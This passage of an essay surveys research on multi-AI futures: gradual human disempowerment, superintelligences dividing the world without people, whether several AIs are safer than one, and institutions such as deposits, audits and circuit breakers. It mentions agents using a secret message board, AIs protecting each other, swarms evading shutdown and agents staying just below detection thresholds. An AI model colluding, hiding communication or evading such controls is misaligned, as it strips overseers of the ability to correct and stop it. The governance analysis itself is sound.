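Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could gradually lose the power to object, even if every AI does what its user asks. People influence society deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as staff and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AIs filled most of these roles instead, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people.

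States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. They depend less on taxing their citizens and often have less reason to listen to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth. The counterexample is imperfect because Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, having governments tax AI companies and share out the money, could make people more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. Culture might not protect people either. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out. An ideology that AIs could spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

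*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters because people would keep some bargaining power as long as the economy needed them for even a few essential tasks. If machines still couldn't maintain power stations, for instance, the engineers who maintain them could strike. The case for gradual disempowerment is strongest if AI eventually takes over nearly every task. A gradual loss of power would also give people more time to respond than a sudden takeover would.

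### Deals with people and deals over their heads

Cooperation between superintelligences could prevent both war and ruinous competition, but people would benefit only if their interests were part of the agreement. In Critch's fastest story, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and they remain at peace with each other, but people still die out.

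Humans might be safer if AIs had to rely on the same institutions as people do. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts when they cooperate and compete with people and with each other. An AI that relied on a court to protect its property would have a reason to oppose letting that court confiscate anyone's property at will. Hanson similarly recommends mixing the institutions of ems and humans. But superintelligences would no longer need human courts if they built their own device to enforce deals, as discussed in the last section. The law could also become too complex for people to use without an AI's help.

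People could benefit even if only some of the AIs cared about them. Suppose two superintelligences split the world's resources 57 to 43, and the stronger one is indifferent to people while the weaker one spends a tenth of its share on them. People would receive 4.3% of everything. In an economy 100 times as large as today's, that would be over four times their present income. They would have received nothing if the indifferent AI had ruled alone, and 10% if the other had. Having two AIs in charge makes both the best and the worst result less likely, provided the indifferent one doesn't object to what the other does with its share.

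Correcting a mistake in such a deal could be difficult. If ten AIs all had to agree to a change, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the change would pass only 11% of the time. A singleton could fix the same mistake on its own if it chose to. Letting a majority change the deal would make corrections easier, but it would also make it easier for the majority to cut people out.

### Are several systems safer than one?

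With several AIs, the first one doesn't have to be perfect. The others might be able to contain it, and developers could learn from its faults before building the next. If two superintelligences were closely matched, people might decide a conflict between them by helping the one that treated them better. That would work if the balance of power were 50 to 49, say, but probably not if it were 60 to 40.

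How much several AIs would help depends on how much damage one can do alone. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of having harmful goals.

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The only AI has harmful goals | 10% |
| At least one of ten independent AIs has them | 65% |
| At least six of ten independent AIs have them | 0.015% |
| Ten AIs share the same training, so all have them or none do | 10% |

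Ten AIs would be much more dangerous than one if any of them could release a deadly virus before the others could respond, but much safer if an AI had to overcome the others to seize power. Competition might lead developers to test less carefully. But even if this doubled each AI's chance of having harmful goals to 20%, the chance that at least six of the ten had them would be only 0.6%.

Evans and colleagues want to make such resistance part of government. They propose that public bodies use AIs with different values, such as fairness or due process, to check each other and the AIs of private companies. For example, a labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might examine whether the government's own risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They borrow the idea from the founders of the United States, who wanted no single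 centre of power to regulate itself.

This plan would work well for catching mistakes that only one side makes. It would work much less well if the labour department's auditor used the same model as the company's hiring software, because the two would probably share blind spots. Baronchelli notes that a market with millions of participants can behave like one with a handful if they all think alike. Governments would therefore have to check how an auditor's developers had trained it, as well as who owned it.

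AIs with different training may still have a common interest in protecting each other, and the last section described the evidence on whether they would. Institutions meant to check each other can also corrupt each other. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. A company whose AI earned enormous profits could use them to influence the agencies that were supposed to audit it.

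### What institutions would have to do

In their essay about the fishing boats, Bariach and Law argue that people should work as seriously on the rules that govern AI agents as on the goals of each model. Some agents will always be badly trained, stolen or deliberately harmful, so the wider system has to withstand them. Laws, reputations and shared norms give people reasons for restraint, but agents don't yet have an equivalent.

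An institution for agents would first have to make restraint pay. Suppose each boat that ignores the whale warning brings home a catch worth $10,000, and the harbour identifies one offender in five. If offenders keep their catch, the fine has to exceed

$10,000 ÷ 0.2 = $50,000

before breaking the rule stops being profitable on average. An AI agent might no longer exist by the time anyone tried to fine it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that agents deposit money before they take on risky work and lose it if they cause harm. Each agent would also have a permanent digital identity tied to a legal owner, as would any agents it created. In the story of the householder's broken internet connection, the FBI would at least have known whom to ask.

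Honest agents may also need protection from cheaper rivals. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may choose one that skips them. Tomašev and colleagues propose certificates that would let safe agents charge more, and taxes on agents that harm others, for instance by filling a shared database with useless text. They also propose watching for any group of agents that accumulates too much computing power, and taxing or investigating it before it becomes strong enough to resist.

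People also need to be able to stop the agents quickly. On 6 May 2010, automated trading sent US stock markets plunging, and they largely recovered within about half an hour. Tomašev and colleagues want automatic circuit breakers that slow or halt agents when their activity surges. The exact thresholds would have to be secret, because capable agents could otherwise stay just below them. Even then, a large group might be hard to stop. According to a post on Hyperdimensional, a swarm could use several companies' models and dozens of cloud providers, so no single company could shut it down.

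Tomašev and colleagues think many agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because regulators can watch interactions between agents more easily than they can read one system's thoughts. That is plausible for agents that trade on a supervised market. But OpenAI's agents had a secret message board, so regulators can't assume they will see everything. The proposed deposits could deter an agent from cheating a customer, but they could not deter a superintelligence that expected to take over the market and the deposits with it.

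Some harms would also come from agents that broke no rule, like the pricing algorithms in the last section. Baronchelli points out that the owners may have authorised every bargain, yet nobody authorised the terms that come to prevail across all of them. Franklin and Rachman observe that the law deals with individuals and organisations. A swarm may be neither, so it may be unclear whom to hold legally responsible. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Today they often can't, because each company controls only its own agents.

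Giving one body authority over all the agents would solve that problem but bring back the dangers of a single power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central systems and turn them against everyone else. Baronchelli prefers to divide powers among institutions, as in financial markets. An exchange has to halt trading within minutes, while a court can take months to decide who should pay compensation, so different bodies can hold these two powers.
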